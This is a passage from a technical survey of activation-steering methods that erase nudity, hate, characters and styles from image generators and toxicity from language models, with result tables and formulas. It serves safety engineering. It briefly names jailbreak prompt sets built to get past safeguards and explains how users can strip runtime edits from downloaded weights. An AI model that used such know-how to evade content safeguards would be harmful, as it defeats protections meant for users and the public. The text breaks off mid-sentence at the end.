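Even when Wu and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, reran CASteer on the same model, detections fell by 96%, from 612 to 24. Detections of male genitalia rose from 7 to 8, however, whereas Gaintseva and colleagues had found that they fell from 10 to 1. These counts are too small to explain the difference, but a developer should check male and female nudity separately.

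CASteer also works on characters and styles. In a user study, people still saw Snoopy in 3% of the pictures made with CASteer and 44% of those made with SPM, an erasure method that trains a small add-on to the model. A second study used prompts that described Mickey Mouse without naming him. People judged CASteer better at removing him in 156 of 185 comparisons, SPM better in 4, and both equally successful in the rest. CASteer has an advantage because it responds to the activations, which can represent Mickey even when the prompt doesn't name him.

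For styles, the language model GPT-4o judged whether each picture was in a given artist's style. With the clipped edit, the share of pictures it recognized as Van Gogh's style fell from 95% to 25%. For other famous artists, whose styles the edit was meant to preserve, the share fell from 95% to 86%.

### Why hate fell less than sexual content

The results are much weaker when one edit has to cover all seven I2P categories. Using the average of the seven categories' vectors, with clipping, reduced the share of inappropriate images from 48.9% to 25.6%, slightly better than the 27.0% that Gaintseva and colleagues report for Receler, a method that requires training. The table gives the figures by category, with the relative reductions on SDXL and SANA for comparison.

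| Category | SD 1.4 before | SD 1.4 after | Fall on SD 1.4 | Fall on SDXL | Fall on SANA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 44.2% | 29.0% | 34% | 47% | 27% |
| Harassment | 37.5% | 25.6% | 32% | 34% | 29% |
| Violence | 46.3% | 27.8% | 40% | 43% | 28% |
| Self-harm | 47.9% | 26.2% | 45% | 43% | 39% |
| Sexual | 60.2% | 20.7% | 66% | 29% | 39% |
| Shocking | 59.5% | 34.0% | 43% | 38% | 32% |
| Illegal activity | 40.0% | 17.6% | 56% | 35% | 40% |

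On Stable Diffusion 1.4, hateful content fell by about a third and sexual content by about two thirds. A single direction probably captures nudity better because nudity varies less in appearance from picture to picture than hate does.

Detector error probably also explains part of the difference between hate and sexual content. In *UnsafeBench* (2024), a comparison of image safety classifiers, Q16 had the best score for detecting hate, 0.533 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But false alarms cannot explain the whole difference. If 9% of images in both categories were false alarms, which was Schramowski and colleagues' rough estimate for Q16, the real reductions would be 43% for hate and 77% for sexual content. Schramowski and colleagues' own method, Safe Latent Diffusion, reduced hate to 22.5% in the comparison where CASteer left 29.0%, so a fair part of what CASteer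 left was removable, though Safe Latent Diffusion left sexual content at 52.4%.

In SDXL the order is reversed, with hate falling by 47% and sexual content by only 29%. These results count against any explanation based only on the nature of hate. The vector for nudity alone cut body-part detections in SDXL by about 91%, so nudity is not especially hard to remove from that model. Part of the weakness therefore seems to come from averaging the vectors.

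Some arithmetic shows how much averaging can cost. Suppose the model represents $k$ kinds of content by unit vectors at right angles to one another. Their average, scaled to length one, is

$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\,(u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_k)$$

If an activation contains an amount $a$ of the first kind and none of the others, the edit leaves $a(1 - \beta/k)$ of it. With seven kinds and $\beta = 2$, five sevenths remains. Real categories overlap, as hate and violence do, so the edit loses less of its strength than this. The loss also varies with how each model arranges the categories, which could explain why the order changes between models.

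A developer who needs to block several categories would do better to keep a separate vector for each. Gaintseva and colleagues suggest adjusting the vectors so that they are at right angles to one another, then applying them in sequence.

### Is a concept one direction?

All of these edits assume that a concept corresponds to roughly one direction in activation space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the term became popular in machine learning after a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions.

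There is good evidence that this is often approximately true in image generators. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which simple linear formulas recover depth and separate foreground from background, using activations from well before the picture is finished, and other work in which adding a single vector gradually changes an attribute of the image. Gaintseva and colleagues mapped the dot product between their Snoopy vector and each patch's activation in one layer of SDXL. The values were high on the patches that became Snoopy and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu or an ordinary dog.

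In another test, they replaced all the cross-attention outputs with the steering vectors, so that the vectors supplied the only information about what to draw. The vector for "hat" produced hats, but only on women or girls, and the vector for a polka-dot dress also produced only female figures. The prompt pairs had described a girl with and without the item. In theory the girl should have cancelled out, so either some trace of her remained in the vector or the model associates hats with women. Generating an image from the vector alone is an easy way to check what an edit will remove, and a developer can do it for most lawful concepts before using the vector.

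*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports that many visual concepts do not vary along a straight line in activation space. If the activations for a calm, an annoyed and a furious face lie on a curve, the straight line from calm to furious does not pass through the annoyed face, and an edit along that line removes the wrong component from the annoyed face's activations.

According to *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), a linear classifier can separate pictures with and without a concept even when the direction from one group to the other changes with the context. A developer may therefore not find one consistent direction to use for editing. For example, a classifier might tell nude from clothed figures in both photographs and woodcuts, even though the shift from clothed to nude differs between the two media. A vector computed from photographs would then have little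 effect on the woodcuts.

Different concepts can also share part of a direction. Wu and colleagues computed a vector for the video-game character Sonic and chose Snoopy as a character the edit should preserve. The clipped edit changed 65% of the activations it should have left alone and missed 21% of those it should have changed. In one of their pictures, erasing Sonic turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog.

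Editing one direction at one layer is not enough to remove a concept. When Gaintseva and colleagues tried to remove anger from a portrait, editing any single layer of SDXL had almost no effect. Editing the last 36 layers was enough to remove Van Gogh's style but left the CLIP score for Snoopy at 57.2, compared with 48.7 when they edited all the layers. They suggest that the later layers deal more with texture than with objects. CASteer's success is therefore evidence that many small linear edits can together remove a concept, which is a weaker claim than that the concept is one direction.

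The approach also seems to work on newer designs without separate cross-attention layers. In *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026), steering vectors removed nudity and celebrities from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 more effectively than the other methods tested.

### What removing a direction guarantees

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from a network's activations, gives an exact definition of successful erasure. The activations have linear guardedness if no linear formula can use them to predict whether the concept is present better than a formula that ignores them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that this holds exactly when the average activation with the concept, $\mu_1$, equals the average without it, $\mu_0$.

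Plain projection meets this condition on the data that produced the vector. Since $s$ points along $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, removing the component along $s$ removes the whole difference:

$$(I - ss^{T})(\mu_1 - \mu_0) = 0$$

CASteer's default setting is a reflection, which does not erase the information in this strict sense. It turns the difference between the means into $-(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, so a linear formula with its sign reversed can detect the concept as easily as before. The rest of the network receives an activation that looks like the opposite of the concept, and it usually generates a harmless image.

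LEACE also asks for the smallest change that achieves guardedness. Among all edits of the form $AX + b$, it chooses the one that solves

$$\min_{A,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|AX + b - X\|^{2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Cov}(AX + b,\, C) = 0$$

where $X$ is the activation and $C$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, prove that plain projection is the solution when the activations have an average of zero and the same spread in every direction, with no correlations. Real activations have no reason to meet those conditions.

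The requirement of a zero average matters in practice. Suppose clothed figures average 2 along the nudity direction and nude figures average 6. Projection moves both groups to 0, a value neither group normally averages. The clipped edit also changes the clothed figures, because 2 is positive. LEACE would instead move both groups to a common average between 2 and 6.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that nonlinear predictors may still recover the concept even when linear guardedness is perfect. For example, if the activations with the concept are $+1$ or $-1$ in equal numbers and those without it are all 0, both groups average 0, but squaring the activations separates them. The rest of an image generator is a nonlinear network, so it may be able to do something similar.

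The reversal in a reflection causes a different problem when a developer wants to replace one concept with another. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva and colleagues found that an unclipped reflection on SDXL turned horses into motorcycles, as intended, but also turned motorcycles into horses. On prompts that asked for a motorcycle, the CLIP score for motorcycles fell from 70.7 to 52.9 and the score for horses rose from 51.8 to 68.3. The paper's method, also called MidSteer, maps the source concept onto the target without the reverse swap, and it left the motorcycle score at 70.7.

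The plain formula did even worse on a language model. Gaintseva and colleagues tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat and measured toxicity on prompts chosen to provoke it. The unedited model scored 0.371. The plain formula gave 0.369 at $\beta = 3$ and 0.380 at $\beta = 5$, and at $\beta = 5$ a score for handling unrelated subjects fell from 8.46 to 3.11. MidSteer lowered toxicity to 0.281 at the same nominal strength and left the score for unrelated subjects at 8.48. MidSteer also needs more data than CASteer, which uses 50 to 210 prompt pairs. It uses 1,000 samples to estimate how the activations vary with the two concepts and 50,000 to estimate how they vary in general.

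## Making the edit act only on the unwanted content

An activation edit runs on every prompt, and most prompts are unrelated to the blocked category. If the edit adds the same vector everywhere, it shifts the activations for a picture of a harbour as much as those for a picture of a nude. Clipping leaves patches unchanged when their activations point away from the concept, but the activations of harmless patches can also point towards it, which is why erasing Sonic damaged Snoopy. Later methods add a learned condition for applying the edit, vary the edit as the image forms, or act on units smaller than a whole direction.

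### Damage to harmless images

Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured the damage on two recent image generators. Z-Image is a diffusion transformer, and Infinity predicts image tokens in sequence instead of removing noise. The researchers tried three linear forms of edit:

- The mean difference adds the average safe activation minus the average unsafe one.
- Linear-ACT rescales and shifts each coordinate of the activation separately.
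- The affine map multiplies the activation by a full matrix learned in training.

The table gives the share of images flagged on unsafe prompts and the CLIP score on ordinary captions. The linear edits ran on every prompt. The last row shows the researchers' method, Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT), at its best settings.

| Edit | Z-Image, flagged | Z-Image, CLIP | Infinity, flagged | Infinity, CLIP |
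|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 0.35 | 31.7% | 0.33 |
| Mean difference | 10.9% | 0.34 | 12.2% | 0.32 |
| Linear-ACT | 1.7% | 0.08 | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Affine map | 6.1% | 0.25 | 5.7% | 0.10 |
| CAT | 7.0% | 0.33 | 4.8% | 0.32 |

Linear-ACT, which turned Infinity's images into near-noise, was almost as destructive on Z-Image. The mean difference lowered the CLIP score by only 0.01 on either model, but doubling its strength on Infinity reduced the score from 0.32 to 0.22. How much damage a linear edit does therefore depends on the map and its strength.

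The edit first degrades images of subjects close to the blocked category. When Konovalova and colleagues removed Snoopy from Flux.1[schnell] without checking whether he was present, the CLIP score for Mickey Mouse fell from 27.4 to 25.0. The score for a legislator, who does not resemble Snoopy, also fell, from 22.6 to 20.1.

Steering can make a language model respond incoherently to prompts unrelated to the unwanted content. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) used bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxic content and steered a model towards refusing to discuss them. Given the prompt "Once upon a time", the unedited model began a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, but with a plain steering vector it continued with a remark about creating an instance of a class in a computer program.

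### A learned condition for when to act

The obvious fix is to check the activation first and edit only if it looks like the unwanted content. Lee, Padhi and colleagues did this for language models in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2025), and called the method CAST. It uses one vector $c$ to recognize a kind of request and another vector $v$ to change the model's behaviour. In simplified form, the rule is

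$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \cos(h, c) > \tau \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the activation and $\tau$ a threshold. With a vector for hate speech as $c$ and one for refusal as $v$, the model should refuse hateful requests and treat the rest normally.

The rule is all or nothing, so a request just below the threshold gets no edit. The decision to edit also comes early in the network, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues object that unsafe content may only become recognizable in deeper layers.

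#### DSAS: a strength for each token

Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS) replaces the switch with a dial. At each layer, a small classifier $h$ estimates how much a token's activation $t$ resembles the unwanted content, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program then blends the original activation with the edited one, $T(t)$:

$$t' = (1 - h(t))\,t + h(t)\,T(t), \qquad h(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta^{T} t + b)}}$$

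A token that scores 0.05 gets the edit at one-twentieth of its full strength. Because $T$ can be any existing edit, a developer can add DSAS to a steering vector that already works.

The training needs very little data. For toxicity, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic sentences as the target, and 32 other sentences as controls that the edit should not change. They trained each classifier on the average activation of a whole sentence, because nobody had labelled which words made a sentence toxic. They first reduced the activations to five dimensions, because a classifier with so few examples and over a thousand dimensions can separate the two groups by chance.

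The separate control set matters when the target is narrow. If the target is a refusal, the controls must be ordinary sentences on other subjects, because a classifier trained only on refusals and sentences about bananas would not learn to leave a fairy tale unedited.

The table shows toxicity on prompts chosen to provoke it. For each method, the researchers picked the edit strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity (how badly the model predicts ordinary text) by at most 5% and lowering the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by at most 3%. LinEAS is an edit trained across all layers together.

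| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Mean difference | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Mean difference with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

DSAS lowered toxicity in every pairing, probably because it spares harmless text, which allows a stronger edit. CAST did well on the largest model but badly on Gemma 2, where even the unconditional vector beat it. The people who ran this comparison were promoting DSAS, and all three models are small by current standards.

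The right strength with DSAS is often above 1, even for edits designed to make the complete change at 1. The edit is calculated from averages over whole sentences, but the classifier picks out the most toxic tokens, which lie further from harmless text than those averages do. On Gemma 2, these tokens were an estimated 2.84 times as far from harmless text as the averages were.

Running the classifiers adds a little time. The two Qwen models generated text about 4% to 7% more slowly with DSAS than without any edit. If a layer's classifier is poor and its scores stay near 0.5, every token gets about half the edit at that layer, and DSAS behaves much like ordinary steering. The developer can turn off the edit at such layers, as Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did in the banana test wherever classifier accuracy was below 75%.

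The evidence on images is more limited. The researchers did not want to publish explicit pictures, so they trained an edit to blur six kinds of object, including castles and elephants, in a one-step diffusion model. The plain vector blurred everything, while DSAS left pictures without the object mostly sharp. But when a picture did contain the object, DSAS usually blurred the whole scene, so it seems to work better for limiting the edit to certain pictures than to certain regions within them. The test also provides little evidence about nudity or violence, which are harder to recognize than objects like elephants.

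#### Conditioned Activation Transport

CAT changes both the edit and the condition for applying it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues argue that the distributions of safe and unsafe activations can differ in shape as well as position. In one of their two-dimensional examples, the unsafe points form a wide oval and the safe points form a tall one with the same centre. Because the two averages are equal, a mean-difference edit does nothing, but a small neural network can learn to move each point to a suitable place.

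The method works as follows:

1. The program averages the activations at a layer over all tokens, which gives one vector $\bar{z}$.
2. A condition $C(\bar{z})$ returns 1 if the vector looks unsafe and 0 if it does not.
3. A network $T$ with a single hidden layer computes where the vector should be.
4. The program adds the same shift to every token:

$$z' = z + \alpha\, C(\bar{z})\,(T(\bar{z}) - \bar{z})$$

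Training uses pairs of unsafe and safe activations, $z_u$ and $z_s$, and minimizes

$$L = \|z_s - T(z_u)\| + \lambda\,\|z_s - T(z_s)\|$$

The first loss term trains the network to move unsafe activations to their safe partners. The second penalizes changes to activations that are already safe, so the network itself learns to change them less.

For the condition $C$, the researchers propose measuring how far the activation is from the centre $\mu_u$ of the unsafe examples, relative to how those examples spread out:

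$$D^2(\bar{z}) = (\bar{z} - \mu_u)^{T}\,\Sigma_u^{-1}\,(\bar{z} - \mu_u)$$

The edit runs if $D^2$ is below a cutoff chosen to include, for example, 95% of the unsafe examples. The cutoff forms an ellipsoid around those examples. An older rule uses a box, which can include more harmless activations at its corners.

The results support the learned map more than the ellipsoid. On Z-Image, the flagged rate was 34.8% with the ellipsoid and 33.9% for the unedited model, and the ellipsoid's figures were identical at all four strengths. The test prompts probably never met its condition. CAT's best result on Z-Image used no condition and relied on the penalty in the training objective, while its best result on Infinity used the box.

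CAT's advantage over a plain vector also varies between models. On Infinity, CAT left 11 flagged images out of 230, while the mean difference left 28 with the same CLIP score. On Z-Image, CAT left 16 and the mean difference with the box condition left 22, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

For sexual content alone, the rate on Z-Image was 7.3% with the mean difference and 4.7% with CAT, but the percentages imply a test set of about 41 images, so the gap is about one image. On Infinity, the rate was 19.5% with the mean difference and 9.8% with CAT, but CAT's CLIP score fell to 0.22. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that even a single category is too complex for a linear edit, but these numbers are too small and too mixed to establish that.

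CAT is also sensitive to its settings. With the box condition on Infinity and a penalty weight of 0.5, about 5% of images were flagged at every strength. At weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the rate was 21% to 31%. When a method works only in the middle of a range, a developer should choose the settings on one set of prompts and report results on another.

Where to edit mattered just as much. Editing the early layers destroyed the images, so the researchers edited only the second half of the text encoder and of the image network. Both edits were necessary on Infinity, because either one alone left the rate of unwanted content above 30%. On Z-Image, editing only the text encoder gave a rate of 2.2%, lower than the 7.0% from editing both.

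Averaging over all tokens is a weakness when the unwanted content fills only a small part of the picture, though it does not always prevent removal. In one of the published examples, CAT removed a swastika from the centre of a spiderweb tattoo, where the mean difference had left it in place. Chrabąszcz and colleagues do not report how long training took, but the network is small, and preparing the 2,070 training pairs probably takes more work than training it.

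### An edit that changes as the image forms

A condition determines whether the edit is applied. The edit itself can also depend on the layer, the denoising step or the current state of the image.

#### SHIFT

SHIFT, the method of Konovalova and colleagues for Flux, keeps the direction fixed and varies the strength. It edits a summary vector from the text encoder as well as the text tokens inside the network. A linear classifier estimates the probability $p$ that the target concept is still present in the activations. The program multiplies the base strength by

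$$\eta = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + \varepsilon} - 1$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The program also caps $\eta$ at a maximum. Ignoring $\varepsilon$ and the cap, the factor is 0.11 at $p = 0.1$, 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 9 at $p = 0.9$. The edit fades as the concept disappears, which prevents it from pushing a picture that is already clean.

In the Snoopy test, adding the classifier raised Mickey Mouse's score from 25.0 back to 26.6 and fully restored the legislator's. Snoopy's score rose slightly, from 13.3 to 16.0, but was still far below the unedited 28.3. For nudity on Flux.1[dev], the classifier improved both the removal of nudity and the preservation of other content. At the same base strength, it reduced detections of exposed body parts from 295 to 215, presumably because the factor can exceed 1 where the concept is strong.

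On the I2P prompts, SHIFT at its higher strength reduced detections in Flux.1[schnell] from 612 to 97, while the best of the other methods left 342. However, image quality worsened, with FID rising from 31.6 to 34.5, the worst in the comparison. On Flux.1[dev], the advantage was smaller. SHIFT left 215 detections with vectors from that model and 152 with vectors from Flux.1[schnell], compared with 173 for UCE, which edits the weights directly.

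Konovalova and colleagues also tested whether the direction needs to change between steps. Snoopy's score fell to 16.1 with a separate vector for each step and to 16.0 with a single shared vector. The choice of which steps to edit mattered much more. When they edited only the last two of the four steps, the score stayed at 26.5, because the first two had already determined that the image would show Snoopy.

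#### Steering Fields

In *Steering Fields*, Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues (2026) argue, by contrast, that a direction computed in advance cannot suit every stage between noise and image, so their method computes a new one at each step. It edits the velocity, the model's prediction of where the latent should move next, rather than a layer's activations. It therefore works on any flow-matching model, regardless of how its layers are built.

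At each step, the program runs the model three times on the same latent. One run uses the user's prompt, one uses an averaged description of what to move towards (clothed people) and one uses an averaged description of what to avoid (nude people). It combines the three velocities as

$$v^* = \frac{v_{\text{src}} + \mu\, v_{\text{tar}} - \lambda\, v_{\text{away}}}{1 + \mu - \lambda}$$

Facchiano and colleagues set both $\mu$ and $\lambda$ to 0.3 for FLUX.1, which simplifies the formula to

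$$v^* = v_{\text{src}} + 0.3\,(v_{\text{tar}} - v_{\text{away}})$$

The bracketed term is a steering vector that the model recomputes for the current image. In a region of sky, the clothed and nude descriptions should produce nearly the same prediction, so the difference should mostly cancel. This is why the method needs no condition.

The researchers tested it on Ring-A-Bell and P4D, two sets of prompts that other teams had built to get past safeguards, with 64 random seeds per prompt. The share of FLUX.1 images in which NudeNet detected nudity fell from 70.7% to 37.3% on Ring-A-Bell and from 55.7% to 24.4% on P4D. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, it fell from 47.3% to 29.0% on Ring-A-Bell and from 44.3% to 23.4% on P4D. These were the best results in the comparison, but the block is still weak, since NudeNet detected nudity in 23% to 37% of the images even with it in place.

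Facchiano and colleagues also compared the method with a fixed steering vector on FLUX.1, trying two layers and several strengths. The best fixed vector left 41.8% on Ring-A-Bell, slightly more than the method's 37.3%. It also changed harmless pictures more, with an FID of 40.6 compared with 34.2, measured against the unedited model's pictures. However, each fixed vector came from a single layer, and Gaintseva and colleagues found on SDXL that editing one layer steers weakly, so a fixed vector at every layer might have closed the gap. Together with the step-by-step test of SHIFT, this comparison suggests that recomputing the direction brings a modest gain.

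That gain requires about three times the usual computation at generation time. The method needs no training, but the researchers generated over 80,000 images to find good values for $\mu$ and $\lambda$. It also did more damage when blocking violence, a broader category. It lowered the flagged share on one test set from 65% to 34%, but the CLIP score fell from 0.31 to 0.28, and its FID of 48.8 was the highest among the methods compared.

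#### ActErase

*ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a two-stage method that replaces parts of an activation instead of shifting all of it. It makes these replacements in the feed-forward layers, which process each image patch separately after the attention layers have mixed information between patches.

Before release, the developer runs the model on a prompt with the unwanted concept and on a harmless one, and gives every entry of each activation an importance score. A mask $M$ selects the entries that matter in the harmless run but matter more in the unwanted one. During generation, the program overwrites the selected entries with stored averages $\bar{x}_s$ from the harmless run and leaves the others as they are:

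$$x' = M \odot \bar{x}_s + (1 - M) \odot x$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and each layer has its own mask.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the I2P prompts, detections of exposed body parts fell from 665 to 6. FID on ordinary captions improved slightly, from 17.0 to 16.7, but the CLIP score fell from 31.4 to 30.4. Preparation took 293 seconds and required no training, whereas TRCE, a strong method that retrains the weights, took 1,567 seconds.

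The mask accounts for nearly all of the method's protection of harmless pictures. Without it, the method removed nudity completely, but FID rose to 84.6. The results are also sensitive to the mask's threshold. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered the attack success rate from 1.9% to 0.7% but increased FID from 16.7 to 36.7.

ActErase harmed related objects more than its overall FID suggests. Sun and colleagues used it to remove one class of object at a time and checked the others with an image classifier. After they removed tench (a kind of fish), French horns or garbage trucks, the classifier recognized the remaining objects in 83% to 85% of pictures, compared with 92% to 96% for TRCE, which removed the targets equally well. ActErase was better at removing churches, which still appeared 4% of the time, compared with 72% for TRCE.

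In one of their tests, replacing activations in the cross-attention layers left 206 detections, while replacing them in the feed-forward layers with the same settings left 6. Gaintseva and colleagues, however, had found that CASteer worked best in the cross-attention layers. The best layers to edit evidently depend on the kind of edit, so a developer who switches methods should test again which layers to edit.

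### Sparse autoencoder features

All of these methods treat the activation as a whole or entry by entry, and neither unit matches a concept neatly. One entry often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation $h$ as a sum of a few features out of a large set:

$$h \approx \sum_i z_i\, w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is its activation, which is zero for most features on any given input. Ideally, one feature represents bare skin and another represents swimwear, so a developer can switch off the first without changing the second.

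Cywiński and Deja applied this idea to image generators in *SAeUron* (2025). They trained autoencoders on activations from many denoising steps of Stable Diffusion, without specifying which concepts to find. To block a concept, they ranked the features by how much more active they were on that concept than on others. During generation, they multiplied the chosen features by a negative number, which goes further than setting them to zero. The same autoencoder can be used for many concepts, so blocking another one requires selecting new features but no new training.

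#### How OrthoEraser protects neighbouring features

Switching off a feature can still cause damage, because features outnumber the dimensions of the activation and their directions have to overlap. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, measure the overlap and remove it from the edit. Their procedure for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 has five steps:

1. They choose the layer at which words such as "nude" most strongly influence the nouns they describe, after subtracting general differences between the two halves of each prompt pair. This was layer 10.
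2. They train a sparse autoencoder on that layer and score each feature by how often it is active times how strongly. The features whose scores rise most from harmless to sensitive prompts are the sensitive ones.
3. They subtract the sensitive features from the activation, run the autoencoder on the result and record how much every other feature has changed. The harmless features that change most are the coupled ones, which a careless edit would damage.
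4. They collect the directions of the coupled features in a matrix $Q$ of perpendicular unit vectors and remove from the sensitive direction $d$ whatever lies among them:

$$d^* = (I - QQ^{T})\,d$$

5. During generation, the program subtracts $\lambda d^*$ from the activation, where $\lambda$ sets the strength.

Suppose the first coordinate represents a harmless feature coupled with nudity, and the sensitive direction is $d = (3, 4)$. Subtracting $d$ would reduce the harmless feature by 3 units. The projection changes $d$ to $(0, 4)$, so the edit leaves the harmless feature intact, but it also leaves any part of the nudity stored along the first coordinate. The edit becomes weaker as a developer protects more features.

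This trade-off hardly appeared in the published test. Detections fell from 646 to 5, while the CLIP score went from 31.34 to 31.33. The CLIP score is a safer comparison than FID, which seems to have been measured differently for different methods. Shi and colleagues report an FID of 1.15, against 16.6 for the nearest rival, but they describe theirs as the distance from the original model's pictures. The rivals' figures look like the usual distance from real photographs, and by that measure even the unedited model scores far above 1.15.

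The autoencoder's input has 768 dimensions, the width of the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the edit probably acts on the encoded prompt rather than on the image. If so, it could miss nudity that the image network adds unprompted, although the I2P result suggests this is rare.

#### Cost and stability

One objection to sparse autoencoders is that somebody has to train an extra network on many activations before blocking anything. This takes little compute for OrthoEraser, whose autoencoder has 3,072 features and about 4.7 million weights. Shi and colleagues ran all their experiments on one graphics card. The compute required would grow quickly for a developer who needed an autoencoder at every layer of a 12-billion-parameter model.

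The objection about stability is harder to answer. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn different features, so "the nudity feature" may partly depend on the training run. Results also vary by layer, with OrthoEraser leaving 5 detections at layer 10, 17 at layer 9 and 24 at layer 3. A developer can train the autoencoder two or three times, select features again each time and check whether the block and its side effects stay the same.

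An autoencoder never reproduces an activation perfectly, so replacing the activation with its reconstruction adds error to every image. OrthoEraser avoids this common problem by subtracting a direction from the original activation, which leaves in place whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

The nudity counts show little clear gain from using features instead of simpler methods. On the same model and prompts, CASteer with clipping left 7 detections and the feature-based OrthoEraser left 5. Features therefore have to be justified by how well they preserve other content. Ordinary captions are a poor test of that, and harmless neighbours of the blocked content, such as swimwear, would be a better one.

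### Side effects on refusals in language models

Researchers found in 2026 that steering a language model for an unrelated trait can also change how often it complies with harmful requests. For example, a developer who adds a vector to make answers more cheerful or concise might find that the model refuses these requests more or less often.

Overlap between directions is a plausible cause. If $r$ is a direction of length one that the model uses for refusing, then adding $\alpha v$ for some other trait also changes the activation along $r$ by

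$$\alpha\,(v \cdot r)$$

Unless the trait direction $v$ is perpendicular to the refusal direction $r$, increasing the trait also moves the model towards or away from refusal. A developer could project $r$ out of $v$, as OrthoEraser does to protect its coupled features. That may not be enough, because later layers can still turn the edit into a change in whether the model refuses. Anyone who steers a language model should therefore measure its refusals on harmful and harmless requests before and after the edit, even if the edit is unrelated to safety.

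### Which method suits which category

For a narrow category such as one cartoon character, a developer can start with a clipped vector or with a classifier that scales the strength of the edit, as in SHIFT. Both need only tens of prompt pairs for a concrete target, and the classifier visibly reduces the damage to similar characters. The same methods work for nudity but need more pairs. Autoencoder features become worthwhile if tests on closely related concepts still show damage, or if the developer expects to block many concepts on one model and can reuse the autoencoder.

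A broad category such as hate or violence needs several edits, because a single averaged direction is weaker on each kind of content. ActErase gives some evidence for this. Sun and colleagues combined separate masks for several I2P categories and reported flagged rates of 8.5% for violence and 9.1% for shocking images, compared with published rates of 40.1% and 42.1% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a nearly identical model. A developer with a few thousand good pairs can use CAT instead, but needs a separate validation set because CAT is sensitive to its settings. With either method, the developer should report results for each subcategory, because a good average can hide a failure on one of them, such as hate symbols.

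A combined category, in which two lawful concepts become unlawful together, calls for a condition that requires both. One natural design gives each concept its own classifier and multiplies their scores:

$$g = h_A(\bar{z})\, h_B(\bar{z})$$

If the classifier for children outputs 0.95 and the classifier for nudity outputs 0.05, their product is about 0.05, and a family photograph stays as it was. The developer can train each classifier on lawful material alone, using clothed children for one and adult nudity for the other. Both classifiers should take the whole image as input, since the evidence for each concept may be in different patches.

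The published tests of DSAS and CAT did not include such a combination, and the design has a serious weakness because the two classifiers' misses add up. If each independently catches 90% of cases, the pair catches only 81%. Neither classifier was trained on the real combination, and the developer cannot lawfully generate it to test them. A developer can test the design on a harmless pair of concepts, such as children and glasses, and it may be good enough where a miss does little harm. For sexual images of children, blocking nudity altogether remains safer.

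## Putting the edit into the released weights

Most of the edits described so far, including CASteer, SHIFT and CAT, run as extra code while the model generates. This works well for a company that runs the model on its own machines. A developer who publishes the weights also has to decide how to deliver the edit, which determines how easily a user can remove it.

### What the downloader receives

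With a runtime edit, the developer publishes the original weights along with the steering vectors and code that applies them. As with an output filter, anyone who downloads the release gets a complete unedited model plus some optional code. Users can delete that code on purpose. They can also lose the edit by accident, because people often load open models into other software, and software that doesn't support the vectors will run the unedited model.

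A folded or trained edit changes the weights themselves, so any program that loads the file runs the edited model.

| | Runtime edit | Folded edit | Trained edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download contains | Original weights and separate code | Changed weights | Changed weights |
| Prompt-only user | Must find a prompt that the edit misses | Must find a prompt that the edit misses | Must find a prompt that the edit misses |
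| Code-altering user | Can leave the code out | Has no code to delete, but can interfere with activations | Has no code to delete, but can interfere with activations |
| Weight-changing user | Has no need to change the weights | Can retrain the model or replace the changed matrices | Can retrain the model |

None of these forms prevents much misuse if the unedited model is already public. For example, anyone who wants Stable Diffusion 1.4 without an edit can download the original. An edited copy may still suit a school or a business that wants safer defaults, but a developer who hopes to limit deliberate misuse has to make the edit before the first release.

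### Folding a projection into a matrix

Gaintseva and colleagues point out that each cross-attention block in SDXL and SANA ends in a plain matrix multiplication. If $h$ is the input to that last step and $W$ its weight matrix, the block outputs $c = Wh$. A runtime projection then removes the component along the steering vector $s$:

$$c' = (I - ss^{T})\,c = (I - ss^{T})\,W h$$

The developer can multiply the two matrices together in advance and save the product in place of $W$:

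$$W' = (I - ss^{T})\,W$$

The new matrix has the same size as the old one, and apart from rounding it gives exactly the same output as the runtime edit. For example:

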